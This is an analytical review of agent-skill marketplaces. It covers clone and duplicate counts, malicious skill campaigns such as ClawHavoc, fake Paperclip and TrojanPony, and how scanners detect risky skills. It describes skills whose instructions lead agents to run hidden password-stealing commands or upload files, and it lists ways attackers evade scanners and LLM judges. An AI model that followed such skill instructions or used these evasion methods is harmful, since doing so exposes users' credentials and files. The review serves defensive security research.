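The clone graph behind the estimate of 56,043 concepts can also merge unrelated skills into one concept. Suppose one skill writes commit messages, another reviews pull requests, and a third combines the two. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark treats such combinations as clones of their sources, so the third skill would be correctly linked to both. The graph would then count all three as one concept, although the first two have nothing in common. A fourth skill that adds a security checklist to the pull-request review would bring security testing into the same concept.

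The largest cluster in the census has 61,651 skills, which is 45% of the collection, and accounts for 76% of the 81,427 redundant entries. It must contain a great many different skills, because if they were all versions of one skill, most pairs among them should be clones. The cluster has 1.9 billion possible pairs, and SkillReuse found only 1.06 million links in the entire collection, so it linked fewer than 0.06% of the cluster's pairs directly. Outside the cluster, 75,819 skills form 56,042 concepts, an inflation of only 1.35.

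A small number of false links could also create a cluster this large. A standard result on random networks implies that about 91,000 links placed at random among 137,470 points would join 45% of them into one cluster. That is one false link for every 55,000 pairs scored. Real errors don't fall at random, so this doesn't prove that the cluster is an artefact. But the benchmark couldn't detect even an error rate many times higher than one in 55,000.

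The 14.6% is therefore firm for the skills in the crawl, because it needs no cutoff and no model. The 66.8% is an estimate that depends on an error rate nobody has measured. The 2.45-fold inflation is much less certain. Zhu and colleagues call it conservative because the cutoff is strict, but chains push it upwards, and they note that chains make it the most sensitive of their figures. Exact duplicates alone give an inflation of 1.17, and the true value is probably between the two.

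### Counts from other collections

The 46.3% figure for shared names that *Skill Roulette* cites comes from *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026), a study by researchers at Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University. They compared only the skills' names, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, in a snapshot of skills.sh from 5 February 2026.

| Collection | What counts as a repeat | Share | Study |
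|---|---|---|---|
| 137,470 skills on SkillsMP | Identical file, leaving out one original | 14.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| 3,797,117 files on GitHub | Identical file, leaving out one original | 50.5% | *GitSkills* |
| 90,052 skills from GitHub | MinHash similarity of at least 0.8 to another skill | 26.9% | Sha and colleagues |
| 11,389 skills from ClawHub | MinHash similarity of at least 0.8 to another skill | 5.4% | Sha and colleagues |
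| 40,285 listings on skills.sh | Same name as another listing | 46.3% | Ling and colleagues |

The last three rows count every member of a group, so three matching skills count as three repeats there but as two in the first two rows.

The first two rows use the same rule but differ by a factor of more than three, partly because the collections differ in size. Suppose every skill on GitHub appeared exactly twice, and a marketplace listed a random tenth of the files. Half of GitHub's files would be redundant, but only about 5% of the marketplace's, because the other copy of a listed file would usually be missing. A partial crawl therefore understates the duplicate rate in the whole population.

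Another reason is that some repositories hold the same file several times, such as once for each brand of agent. Seddik used the *GitSkills* data but counted each skill only once per repository and left out forks and files with invalid metadata. This gave 2,193,119 adoptions of 1,612,846 distinct skills, so about 26% of adoptions were repeats, roughly half the *GitSkills* figure.

*GitSkills* relied on GitHub's code search, which covers a fork only if it has more stars than the original. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found 67,264 forks of six popular skill collections. Only 6,516 of them had received any change more than five minutes after they were created. Including these forks in a census would add about 60,000 untouched copies of whole collections, most of which may never have been used.

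ClawHub's rate may be low because authors have to upload each skill, while a marketplace that indexes GitHub picks up copies automatically. Sha and colleagues found their highest rate, 65.0%, in a set of 932 selected GitHub skills, probably because people copy popular skills most. Collections that researchers assemble to test scanners also contain repeats; *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) had 852 among its 8,414 harmful records.

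The name-based figure for skills.sh is the hardest to interpret. Ling and colleagues describe nearly half of the listings as duplicates and think the true share is probably higher, since the count misses renamed or paraphrased copies. The count could also be too high, because two people can independently write skills called "code-review". The team compared embeddings of names and descriptions as well, but these didn't reliably separate true duplicates from loosely related skills.

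### The same skill on several marketplaces

Some apparent duplicates are a single folder listed on two marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues collected skills in March 2026 and removed 20% of those they downloaded because they were identical to skills from another source. They apparently added the sources in order, and the removed skills came from the last two, making up 11% of the skills from skills.sh and 33% of those they found on GitHub themselves.

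Most of this overlap probably comes from sources listing the same GitHub folders, not from copying. The 20% is also a poor measure of copying within each source, because the team had probably removed most of those copies before comparing sources.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, found a smaller overlap. They searched four marketplaces (ClawHub, SkillsMP, SkillHub and SkillNet) for software engineering skills and kept 11,497, of which 722, or 6.3%, were on more than one marketplace. They matched skills by repository address, which finds a folder listed twice but misses a copy in a different repository. Their searches also returned only part of each marketplace, which lowers the chance of finding a skill on two of them.

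The searches in the same study returned 775,790 results, and removing repeated listings within each marketplace left 29,416. This probably doesn't mean that 96% of skills are copies, because the team ran 110 search terms on each site and the same listing could appear many times. The 22% reduction in *OpenSkillRisk* isn't a measure of overlap either, because it also reflects filters for length and language.

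### Copies, templates and coincidences

Even a correct link in the clone graph doesn't prove copying. Zhu and colleagues say that their 1.06 million pairs may include similar skills developed independently, and that only evidence such as a fork record or a dated history can show whether one was copied from the other.

Templates can produce such pairs, as they did with Sha and colleagues' helper skills for the diabetes and turtle papers. Language models can too. In *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab*, the software engineer Den Odell (2026) describes collections in which dozens of files share one structure. In one popular repository, the first commit included instructions telling Claude Code to generate eight categories of skills over twelve weeks. Another collection turned the text of a well-known website on software architecture into more than 50 skills. Anyone else who did the same would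 produce similar skills without seeing the first set. Odell doesn't identify the collections or indicate how common such cases are.

SkillReuse has no control for this. SkillTrace's cutoffs provide one, but its developers haven't published a comparable clone census of SkillsMP.

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of actual copying into software projects. The study looked for the sources of 23,199 skills from GitHub projects among 18,463 skills from skills.sh with at least 20 installs. A match needed the same name and some shared text. The measure of shared text was the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in the same order in both files, divided by the files' average length.

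They checked this rule by reading pairs near the cutoff of 0.1. All 30 sampled pairs with the same name but a score below 0.1 were independent. Of 30 pairs scoring between 0.1 and 0.3, 28 were reuse. A shared name alone is therefore weak evidence of copying, but it is quite strong evidence when the texts also overlap a little. This also casts doubt on Zhu and colleagues' 67%, since skills that share a name may have no common origin.

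By this rule, 3,709 of the project skills, or 16.0%, came from skills.sh. Another 76.0% had no match, and the rest lacked the metadata needed for the test. The 16.0% figure probably underestimates total copying, because it leaves out renamed copies and skills copied from anywhere else.

Among the matched skills, 70.3% were at least 99% similar to their source. Zhu and colleagues had concluded that most copies are edited, because only 3% of the pairs in their name-based families were identical. Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues compared the members of a family with one another, so they counted two edited versions of the same original as a modified pair, and might have counted two unrelated skills with the same name as one too. Gao and colleagues compared each project's skill with its closest source. Their method is the better guide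 to what people do when they copy a skill, and most people leave it unchanged or nearly unchanged.

Collections of skills differ greatly from ordinary projects. Gao and colleagues began with 110,090 skills in 6,876 repositories that were not on skills.sh. They removed repositories whose description suggested a collection, and then any with more than 18 skills. Most of this second group were libraries and marketplaces. The two steps removed 15% of the repositories (1,000) but 79% of the skills.

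Seddik found a similar concentration across GitHub. In that data, 64.2% of repositories share no skill with any other repository, and a small number are the source of almost all copies. People copied whole catalogues or bundles far more often than single skills.

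## Does finding copies help to find harmful skills?

Attackers who publish harmful skills usually copy in two ways. They take a useful skill that somebody else wrote, so that people have a reason to install theirs, and they put the same payload into many skills. Once an investigator has confirmed one harmful skill, searching for its payload finds more of the attacker's skills. Searching for the useful part finds the original skill and others that reuse it. Clone detectors such as SkillReuse compare whole SKILL.md files, in which the useful part usually takes up most of the text, so they mostly match a harmful skill to legitimate skills that share its useful part.

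### What attackers copied in four campaigns

In 2026, security companies uncovered four large campaigns that relied on copies. Each company sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from alarming figures. Some published the names or file hashes behind their counts, so outsiders can check those counts.

The attackers behind the ClawHavoc campaign reused one trick hundreds of times on ClawHub. In February, the security company Koi (2026) attributed 335 of the 341 harmful skills in its audit to them. The skills had professional-looking descriptions and a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, this meant pasting in a command that fetched a password-stealing program from the attackers' server. The attackers also reused names. For example, they published about two dozen skills called wallet-tracker followed by five random characters, and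 did the same with youtube-summarize, yahoo-finance and others. Koi's report advertises its product, but it also lists all 341 names.

The size of the campaign is uncertain. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 harmful skills on ClawHub, out of more than 10,700. Antiy, another security company, had already tied 1,184 to 12 accounts by 5 February, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. One of those accounts had uploaded 677.

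Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied a whole project and waited before adding anything harmful. On 2 July the attacker copied all the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with several skills, into a GitHub organisation with nearly the same name. By 5 July skills.sh listed the copied skills, whose files were still unchanged. On 11 July the attacker put the same setup file in seven places in the repository. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. Vercel and GitHub removed everything on 2 August, within 12 hours of a warning from Zenity Labs.

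The install counters for these skills added up to more than 1.7 million by then, but the site counts installs rather than users. The skills came in one bundle and several had counters near 300,000, so much of the total may be the same installs counted once per skill.

Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) describes FakeGit, a larger operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or as Model Context Protocol servers. The attackers copied a project's name and introduction, and sometimes its developer's profile. One repository imitated ComposioHQ's collection of Claude skills, which has more than 67,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). One account name differed from a real developer's by a single character. The instructions in these repositories led to a ZIP file containing malware. The ZIP file for a supposed connector to the data platform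 Databricks held three files, none related to Databricks.

Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 repositories across the whole operation. The most downloaded examples it names are a web-page parser and a résumé reader, so the total doesn't measure how many people installed a fake skill.

AIR Security documented the fourth campaign, TrojanPony, on 26 November. In late July, one GitHub account had published "improved" versions of popular skills, including ponytail, which makes an agent write as little code as possible. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that these versions worked like the originals but contained a hidden Windows program. The account has since disappeared, but 413 forks of its repositories remain online. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) lists the most copied as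 ponytail-improved, with 125 copies, and ratchet, with 85.

AIR Security counted 487 repositories, not victims. Besides the 413 forks, there were 51 repositories for a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 that belong to an honest developer, and three for fake AI applications, according to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*. On the day of the count, skills.sh still listed one malicious copy, which three scanners had passed. When scanners miss a payload, tracing copies of a confirmed sample could find harmful skills that checking each skill separately doesn't.

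### Following the clone graph from 938 risky skills

Koi found ClawHavoc by checking every skill on ClawHub, and Zenity Labs found the fake Paperclip skills by running a large batch of skills and watching what they did. Neither started from a clone graph. Zhu and colleagues tested most directly whether a clone graph helps to find harmful skills, using the graph from their census of 137,470 skills on SkillsMP.

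They first searched all the skills for code patterns associated with six kinds of security weakness, and 938 matched. They then collected every skill that the graph links directly to one of these. They found at least one clone for 760 of the 938 skills. The 16,587 links led to 6,376 skills by 2,301 authors, and 96% of the links joined skills by different authors.

| Pattern in the code | Matching skills | Clone links | Links that keep the pattern |
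|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting: runs an attacker's code in another visitor's browser | 613 | 10,224 | 15% |
| SQL injection: slips commands into a database query | 232 | 5,723 | 22% |
| Passwords or keys written into the file | 72 | 687 | 12% |
| Unsafe eval: runs a user's text as code | 64 | 1,379 | 8% |
| Reverse shell: gives another computer control of the command line | 37 | 338 | 48% |
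| Command injection: lets a user add commands to a program call | 24 | 210 | 10% |
| All | 938 | 16,587 | 16% |

A skill can match several patterns, so the rows add up to more than the total.

Only 2,676 of the links (16%) led to a skill with the same pattern. The other 84% led to similar skills without the risky code.

Many of the 938 aren't malware. A skill that teaches security testing has to show what an attack looks like. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "Pentest Commands", which contains SQL injection attacks for testers to try. Nine of its 16 clones also contain such attacks. Another skill, "Linux Privilege Escalation", has 22 clones, eight of them with reverse-shell code. The test therefore measures how often risky-looking code appears in related skills, and a marketplace that removed everything the test found would lose a lot of teaching material.

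A clone of a matching skill is still more than 20 times as likely to match one of the patterns as a skill picked at random (16% versus 0.7%). Copying probably explains part of this, but so does subject matter, since two people who independently write lessons on SQL injection will both include an example of it.

A bigger problem with the test is that the pattern search covered the entire collection, so any clone that contains a pattern should already be among the 938. If Zhu and colleagues used the same patterns to check the clones, the graph found no matching skills that the search had missed. Their introduction describes the 2,676 as related skills that also match, but only 938 skills match, so the 2,676 must be links.

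The graph added at least 5,438 skills that match none of the patterns. Some of these could contain the same weakness in a form that the patterns don't match, which would be a real benefit of tracing clones, but Zhu and colleagues don't report checking for this. They recommend using the links only to decide which skills to inspect next. That is reasonable, but I would restrict it further, to particular cases.

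The graph is most useful when the first harmful skill was found in a way that is hard to repeat across a marketplace, such as through a victim's complaint or an analyst's close reading. If a pattern search found it, running the same search on the other skills is simpler than using the graph.

### Why the closest matches are usually harmless

Zhu and colleagues also looked at confirmed malware from the ClawHavoc campaign, whose install commands are encoded in base64, which makes them unreadable at a glance. They decoded the commands and found 22 skills in the collection that download the campaign's password stealer from its known server. Three accounts had published these skills.

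The closest relatives of these 22 skills in the clone graph had clone scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but most had the same legitimate body without the payload. Only three of the 231 possible pairs among the 22 skills were linked. Those three links involve at most six skills, so an investigator who started from any of the other 16 or more and followed its direct links would have found no other skill with the payload.

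A harmful skill can resemble the legitimate skill it was copied from far more than it resembles other harmful skills. As an invented example, suppose a legitimate skill contains 2,000 different five-word sequences, and an attacker copies it and adds a 50-word "Prerequisites" section at the end. The copy has 2,050 sequences and shares 2,000 of them with the original, so their Jaccard similarity is 2,000/2,050, or 0.98. If the attacker adds the same section to a skill of equal length on another subject, the two harmful skills share only the 46 sequences inside the added section, out of 4,054 in total, for a similarity of 0.01. SkillReuse uses a different formula, but the long body dominates its score too. A stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because the harmless relatives are already among the closest matches.

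Comparing bodies works better when the attacker reuses the body too. The two dozen wallet-tracker skills probably had much the same text, so a clone detector given one could find the rest, though not the youtube-summarize family. It could also catch harmful skills that return under a new name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that after ClawHub removed a malicious skill called clawhub on 3 February, researchers found a variant named clawdhub1 still active with nearly 100 installs.

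The fake Paperclip skills would have been harder to catch this way. Until 11 July they were identical to the real ones. After that date, the harmful command was in the separate setup file, which the main skill files only referred to. SkillReuse doesn't open such files.

### Features that connect an attacker's skills

An investigator can look for several things that skills have in common besides the body:

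| Shared feature | What a search for it can find | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Body | The imitated original, honest copies of it, and re-uploads of the same harmful skill | The attacker's other skills cover different subjects |
| Payload | Skills on any subject with the same harmful file or command | The attacker changes the payload for each skill |
| Server address | Skills, packages and applications that contact the same attacker | The address is hidden or belongs to a public service |
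| Publisher account | Everything else the account has uploaded | The attacker uses a new account each time, or a stolen one |
| Fork record | Copies made with GitHub's fork button | People paste or upload the copy instead |

A shared server address can connect skills that look unrelated. Koi listed three skills, including bybit-agent, separately from ClawHavoc because they used a different lure, a fake program called AuthTool. But their Mac command, once decoded, contacts the same IP address as ClawHavoc's, so the same people were probably behind both.

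An address search could also have shortened the Paperclip campaign. On 13 July the attacker published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, as part of a second fake project that imitated the tool Browser Use. Defenders spotted it in under two hours, and spotted another package, published on 20 July, within an hour. Both packages sent stolen data to the web domain that the Paperclip setup file had been using since 11 July. A search for that domain in the files behind skills.sh on 13 July would have found the harmful skills 20 days before they were removed.

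Some addresses are weak evidence because harmless skills use them too. ClawHavoc's Mac instructions pointed to glot.io, a public site for sharing code, and another harmful skill in Koi's audit sent stolen data to webhook.site, which anybody can use. FakeGit's malware looks up its current server in a record on the Polygon blockchain, so a search of the downloaded files wouldn't reveal the address.

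Some payloads are easier to match than others. The seven copies of the Paperclip setup file were identical, so a single hash finds them all. Help Net Security's *GitHub-hosted malware campaign uses split payload to evade detection* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Netskope started with a fake OpenClaw installer, found the same malicious program in repositories run by other accounts, and connected more than 300 packages through shared tools and servers.

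Hashes are much less useful against FakeGit. Island gives hashes for ten of the ZIP files, and all ten are different. But the arrangement inside stays the same: a short launcher, a renamed program that runs Lua scripts, and a harmful script disguised as a text file, icon or licence. A rule that looks for this arrangement could catch packages that match no known hash.

Investigators also have to choose the right part of the payload to match. TrojanPony's hidden program is a renamed copy of the genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, and the harmful code is in a library file next to it. Matching the updater alone would implicate any project that legitimately includes it.

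The publisher account was very useful for finding harmful skills in ClawHavoc, where 12 accounts supplied all 1,184 skills that Antiy reported. It is almost no use for FakeGit, whose 7,600 repositories came from about 6,600 accounts.

GitHub's fork records link the 413 TrojanPony copies without any need to compare text. Collections such as *GitSkills* would probably miss these copies, though, because they leave out most forks.

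### Honest authors whose work was copied

A marketplace could automatically hide every skill that scores 0.94 or more against a confirmed harmful one. After ClawHavoc, this rule would have hidden mostly harmless relatives of the 22 skills. After the Paperclip attack, it would probably have hidden the real Paperclip skills along with the fake ones. Attackers prefer to copy popular work, so the rule would hurt well-known authors most. An attacker could also use it to get a competitor's skill hidden.

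Dates can help to identify the original. For example, the real Paperclip project existed before 2 July, but the fake organisation didn't. Being first doesn't show that a skill is safe, though, and most later copies are harmless.

Even a confirmed payload doesn't prove that the publisher meant harm. In TrojanPony, the attacker used a stolen access token to add malicious files to 20 repositories belonging to the developer Akagi201. The files needed to be removed, but banning the account would have punished a victim. Some of the people who forked the fake skills may also not have known what was in them. Island found more than 600 listings of FakeGit repositories on public directories such as LobeHub and Glama, and some of those sites had copied the attackers' instructions, including the download link.

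Collaborators can be innocent too. The fake OpenClaw installer that Netskope investigated listed a developer who had a well-regarded project of their own. The attackers had invited this developer to contribute before the launch, and the developer wrote working code for the installer, possibly in good faith.

A match between bodies is still useful for finding the original, which an investigator can then compare with the copy. One sign to check for is a publisher name that imitates the original author's, as the fake Paperclip organisation's did, since an ordinary copier has little reason to do this. The investigator can also check what the copy adds. In ClawHavoc it was a section with an install command, and in TrojanPony it was a Windows program inside a skill that consists mostly of instructions. Reading a few added lines takes much less time than reading a whole skill, but plenty of honest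 copies also add something, so somebody still has to judge whether the addition is harmful.

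## How do scanners judge whether a skill is risky?

The research-lookup skill, published by the GitHub account K-Dense-AI, finds papers and web sources for an agent. It reads an API key (a password for an online service) from an environment variable and sends it with each question to OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' language models. Its instructions also include a command that downloads an installer from Parallel, a search service the skill uses, and runs it immediately. A password stealer could do both of these things. Nobody has shown that research-lookup is harmful, so it is a useful test for the five kinds of evidence scanners use: lists of known malware, patterns in the files, the path data takes through a program, a language model's reading of the skill, and a record of what happens when the skill runs.

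### Known malware

The simplest check looks for files already identified as malware. A scanner hashes each file and searches for the hash in a database, or passes the file to antivirus engines. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes a service that uses more than 70 antivirus engines and blocklists. Antivirus engines can sometimes recognise a file whose hash is new, because some look for signatures, which are fragments typical of known malware, and others use heuristics.

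Skills are a poor fit for this method because many of them contain little except text. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) gives the example of a "Yahoo Finance" skill from the ClawHub account hightower6eu. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, which linked to malware but did not contain it. Its setup instructions sent Windows users to a ZIP file on GitHub, protected with the password "openclaw", and Mac users to a script on glot.io. When VirusTotal analysed the programs behind these links, several engines flagged the Windows program as malware and 16 flagged the Mac one.

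A lookup should correctly find no match for the research-lookup skill, but it would also find none for a password stealer written yesterday. A match is therefore strong evidence of harm, while finding none is only weak evidence that a skill is safe. Some scanners use lookups only for the files they suit. The documentation for Cisco's open-source *Skill Scanner* lists a VirusTotal hash check for binary files only.

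### Pattern rules

Pattern rules describe suspicious text or bytes in general terms, so they can match files that nobody has reported. Many are regular expressions, a notation for text with variable parts. YARA, a rule language that malware researchers use, combines such expressions with conditions. This invented YARA rule looks for a command that downloads a program and runs it at once:

```
rule download_and_run
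{
    strings:
        $download = /curl[^\n]*https?:/
        $run = /\|\s*(ba)?sh/
    condition:
        $download and $run
}
```

The first expression matches the download command `curl` followed by a web address on the same line. The second matches a vertical bar followed by `sh` or `bash`, which passes the downloaded text to the command line. The rule fires only if a file contains both.

A rule that matches `curl` download commands would flag research-lookup, because of the Parallel installer, and also a security guide that warns readers never to run such a command. It would miss the ClawHavoc skills whose download command was in base64, since `curl` doesn't appear until somebody decodes the text. A rule's author could add a pattern for decoded text that goes straight to the command line, but somebody has to think of each trick before a pattern can be added for it.

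Scanners often add up weak signals instead of treating each match as an alarm. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, score a skill from 0 to 100 on five measures and take a weighted sum:

| Measure | What raises the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Matches with more than 50 regular expressions, relative to file length | 0.15 |
| Statistics | Content whose bytes look encoded or encrypted | 0.20 |
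| Data flow | A path from a secret to the network | 0.30 |
| Imports | Unusual combinations of code libraries | 0.15 |
| Mismatch | Code that does things SKILL.md doesn't mention | 0.10 |

SkillsMetric flags a skill at 25 points. Patterns contribute at most 15, so they can't trigger a flag alone, but a complete data-flow path contributes 30 and can. A skill gets 5 extra points if two of the measures detect something and 10 if at least three do. The statistics don't count toward this bonus because they overlap with the patterns.

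SkillsMetric was tested on 266 harmful skills, most of them made by inserting payloads into real skills. It caught 26 of the 28 that steal data. It caught 5 of the 12 that rely on prompt injection, and those 5 had code blocks that matched its patterns. It caught none of the 11 that delete or damage the user's files. A harmful skill can delete a project folder with the same Python function that a legitimate clean-up script uses, so a rule against that function would flag many legitimate scripts. The counts per attack are small, but because of this overlap, SkillsMetric would probably miss such skills in a larger test too.

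### Following a secret through the code

A pattern rule can find that a script reads a password and that it contacts the internet, but it can't tell whether the password is what the script sends. Data-flow analysis, or taint analysis, can. It marks the value that comes from a sensitive source, follows it through every assignment and function call, and reports if the value reaches a sink, such as a network request. This is the relevant part of research-lookup, simplified:

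```
key = os.getenv("OPENROUTER_API_KEY")
headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + key}
requests.post(OPENROUTER, headers=headers, json=question)
```

The first line is a source, so the analysis marks `key`. The second line builds `headers` from `key`, so the analysis marks `headers` too. The third line sends `headers` over the network, so the analysis reports a path from a secret to an outside server.

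That report is accurate, and the behaviour is normal because the key goes to the company that issued it. The analysis would report the same path if the address in the third line belonged to an attacker. It narrows the question to one address, but a person or another tool still has to identify its owner.

How well a scanner traces data depends on the programming language. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) traces Python values between functions, but for JavaScript and shell scripts it only checks whether a source and a sink appear in the same file. An attacker could therefore avoid the check by reading credentials in one JavaScript file and sending them from another. Cisco's scanner also handles languages separately, with one analyser for Python files and another for chains of shell commands.

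### Program analysis across prose and code

In a skill, the path may also run through the instructions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, use the example of a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Step 5 of its instructions packs the edited slides into a file. Step 6 orders the agent always to run a "backup script" on that file, and the script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server. The instructions alone look like a routine precaution. The script alone could be an ordinary upload tool. (The skill is probably a research demonstration, although the paper presents it as a real-world find. Its repository is called promptinject-agent-skills, and the server's name matches SkillJect, a published attack method.)

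Their scanner, SCS, turns the instructions into a kind of program so that it can analyse both parts together:

1. It splits SKILL.md into steps at headings, list items and code blocks.
2. A language model translates each step into short statements, using only a fixed list of 28 operations such as `read_file`, `get_env`, `http_post` and `run_script`. A step like "format the answer as a summary" produces no statement.
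3. A conventional parser checks the statements. If one uses an operation that isn't on the list, or a variable that doesn't exist yet, SCS returns it to the model with the error.
4. SCS analyses the bundled scripts in the same way and joins everything into one graph. The points are statements, and links show where one statement uses another's result or controls whether it runs.
5. It labels every value with its trustworthiness (four levels), its sensitivity (five levels, from public to secret) and the operations that produced it. A value made from several others takes the least trusted and most sensitive of their labels. SCS repeats this until no label changes.
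6. Fixed rules look for dangerous combinations, such as a sensitive value that reaches a network operation, or hidden text that the skill decodes and then runs.

For the PowerPoint skill, the joined statements look roughly like this:

```
deck = run_script("pack.py", folder)     # instructions, step 5
run_script("file_backup.py", deck)       # instructions, step 6
data = open(deck)                        # inside file_backup.py
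http_post(OUTSIDE_SERVER, data)          # inside file_backup.py
```

The file now has a continuous path from step 5 to the server, so the rule for sensitive values can apply. The language model is used mainly for translation. It helps judge harm only when a sentence seems to tell the agent to override its rules, because a security lesson may quote such a sentence without instructing the agent to follow it.

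Translation is reasonably reliable. Zhao and colleagues took one instruction step from each of 400 ClawHub skills and had two people specify what a correct translation must contain. Five language models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps fully correctly. At that rate, a skill with 20 steps would have at least one error about three times in four if errors were independent, though most errors would probably not affect the verdict.

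The main test used 117 harmful and 117 harmless skills, and ran each scanner that needs a language model with the same five models. These are the averages for SCS and four of its competitors:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | Lowest and highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | 80.2% | 95.2% | 86.9% | 85.2–89.0% |
| A.I.G (Tencent) | 82.0% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 67.0–88.7% |
| MalSkills (academic) | 61.8% | 93.7% | 74.2% | 70.2–80.4% |
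| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | 62.8% | 89.7% | 73.8% | 69.3–77.0% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 63.3% | 88.2% | 73.6% | 65.0–78.7% |

SCS leads A.I.G by four points on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on which A.I.G did badly. Over the other four models the two average 87.2% and 86.9%, too small a difference to matter on a test of this size. Better reasons to prefer SCS are that its results depend less on the model and that it used about a quarter as many tokens as A.I.G.

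SCS still flagged 28 of the 117 harmless skills on average, or 24%. Zhao and colleagues don't break these false alarms down by cause. One likely cause is the rule for sensitive values, which has no exception for a legitimate destination as they describe it. If SCS labels an OpenRouter key as secret, the rule would probably fire on research-lookup too. SCS can also miss a risky skill when a private file has an uninformative name, since it infers sensitivity partly from paths.

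SCS also scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills and flagged 2,473 candidates. Sandbox runs and a review of the evidence confirmed 627 of them as malicious. Two accounts had published 552 of these, including 354 from hightower6eu, the source of the "Yahoo Finance" skill. Much simpler rules could have found most of these skills, so the scan is weak evidence of how well SCS finds attacks that cross from prose into code.

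### Comparing the stated purpose with the behaviour

An LLM judge reads a skill's files and, unlike fixed rules, can take the skill's purpose into account. VirusTotal's judge, Code Insight, uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to summarise what a skill does, regardless of how the skill is described. This is how VirusTotal caught the "Yahoo Finance" skill.

Other scanners compare what a skill claims to do with what it does. ClawHub's reviewing program, ClawScan, considers whether a skill's name, description, permissions and contents fit together. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that powerful behaviour is acceptable if it is expected, disclosed and proportionate. ClawHub therefore reports a risk level, which reflects how much power the skill has, separately from a status, which advises the user what to do. A skill that publishes posts can be a medium risk and still match its description exactly.

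Wu and colleagues formalize this comparison using a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data over the network. They compare the capabilities that a skill's metadata declares with those that its code and instructions actually use. Capabilities that are used but not declared are undisclosed, and those that are declared but not used are unnecessary. Research-lookup's use of the key and the outside service counts as undisclosed only if its author left them out of the metadata, even by mistake.

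The team found at least one mismatch in 80% of the 49,943 ClawHub skills it examined, and its classifier attributed 81% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight. A mismatch alone is therefore almost useless as a warning, but its type helps. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a summary by the same company's threat researchers, reports that the classifier attributed hostile intent to 96% of mismatches involving instructions that manipulate the agent, 56% of those involving credentials and only 10% of those involving files. Nobody confirmed these classifications by running the skills. The method also measures disclosure rather than harm, so a skill that openly offers to "back up" files to an attacker's server could pass the comparison.

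Scanners can agree on what a skill does and still rate its risk differently, as published audits of research-lookup show. On 14 April, Snyk's *research-lookup* (2026) rated it a medium risk because web pages it retrieves could contain instructions for the agent and because OpenRouter's answers shape later prompts. On the same day, *research-lookup* (2026) from Socket, another security company, called it suspicious but accepted that its behaviour mostly matched its purpose and that the services were real. A week later, Socket's *research-lookup* (2026) on a copy in another K-Dense-AI repository described its use of credentials as proportionate and found no clear malicious behaviour, but kept the warning. Agent Trust Hub rated a copy from a different repository as safe and treated the calls to OpenRouter as the skill's main function.

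These verdicts differ over how much unavoidable risk deserves a warning, and none of them is a finding of theft. Socket was harsher about another author's skill, which passes the user's key for the note-taking service Notion to a script of unknown origin. Socket's *research* (2026) judged this disproportionate for a research tool, since nobody could check where the key would go.

LLM judges have two further weaknesses. First, the verdict can change with the model, as the spread in A.I.G's scores shows. Cisco's scanner can repeat the analysis and keep the findings that appear in most runs, which should reduce random variation. Second, the attacker writes the text the judge reads, and repeating the analysis doesn't help with that. Unit 42 concedes that somebody who knew its method could write a description to confuse the model.

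### Running the skill

*SkillSentry* (2026) points out that reading a skill can show that it contains code to upload a file, but not whether that code will ever run. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents handle harmful skills, found that the best outside scanner that only reads files flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. Dynamic analysis runs the skill instead of only reading it.

Sandbox tests usually run a skill in an isolated container that holds decoys, such as fake keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to send anywhere. An agent with the skill installed carries out a task while monitoring programs record its network traffic, file changes and system calls (requests from a program to the operating system). *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports such a test of 4,287 suspicious skills. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious,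 so the recorded behaviour was usually not enough to show that a skill was malicious.

The opposite error, missing a risky skill, is harder to measure. A payload may run only on a certain date or when a certain file or account is present, and a sandbox that doesn't meet the condition records nothing harmful. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a program that partly solves this by building a test environment for each skill. It prepares the files and fake credentials that the risky part of the skill seems to need, and supplies stand-ins for missing applications, such as a fake Gmail command. SkillSentry also uses the skill's source to decide what to test. It then runs the same task without the skill, so that anything the agent would have done anyway doesn't count against the skill.

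The result of running a skill also depends on the agent, which may refuse to cooperate. When Chen and colleagues ran harmful skills from their SkillsMetric collection, a decoy credential leaked in 1 of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models received different sets of skills, so these rates aren't directly comparable. A scanner that flagged skills only when credentials leaked would have passed nearly all of these harmful skills. The test collection by Guo and colleagues accounts for this by recording whether the agent obeyed an injected instruction, refused it or was unaffected.

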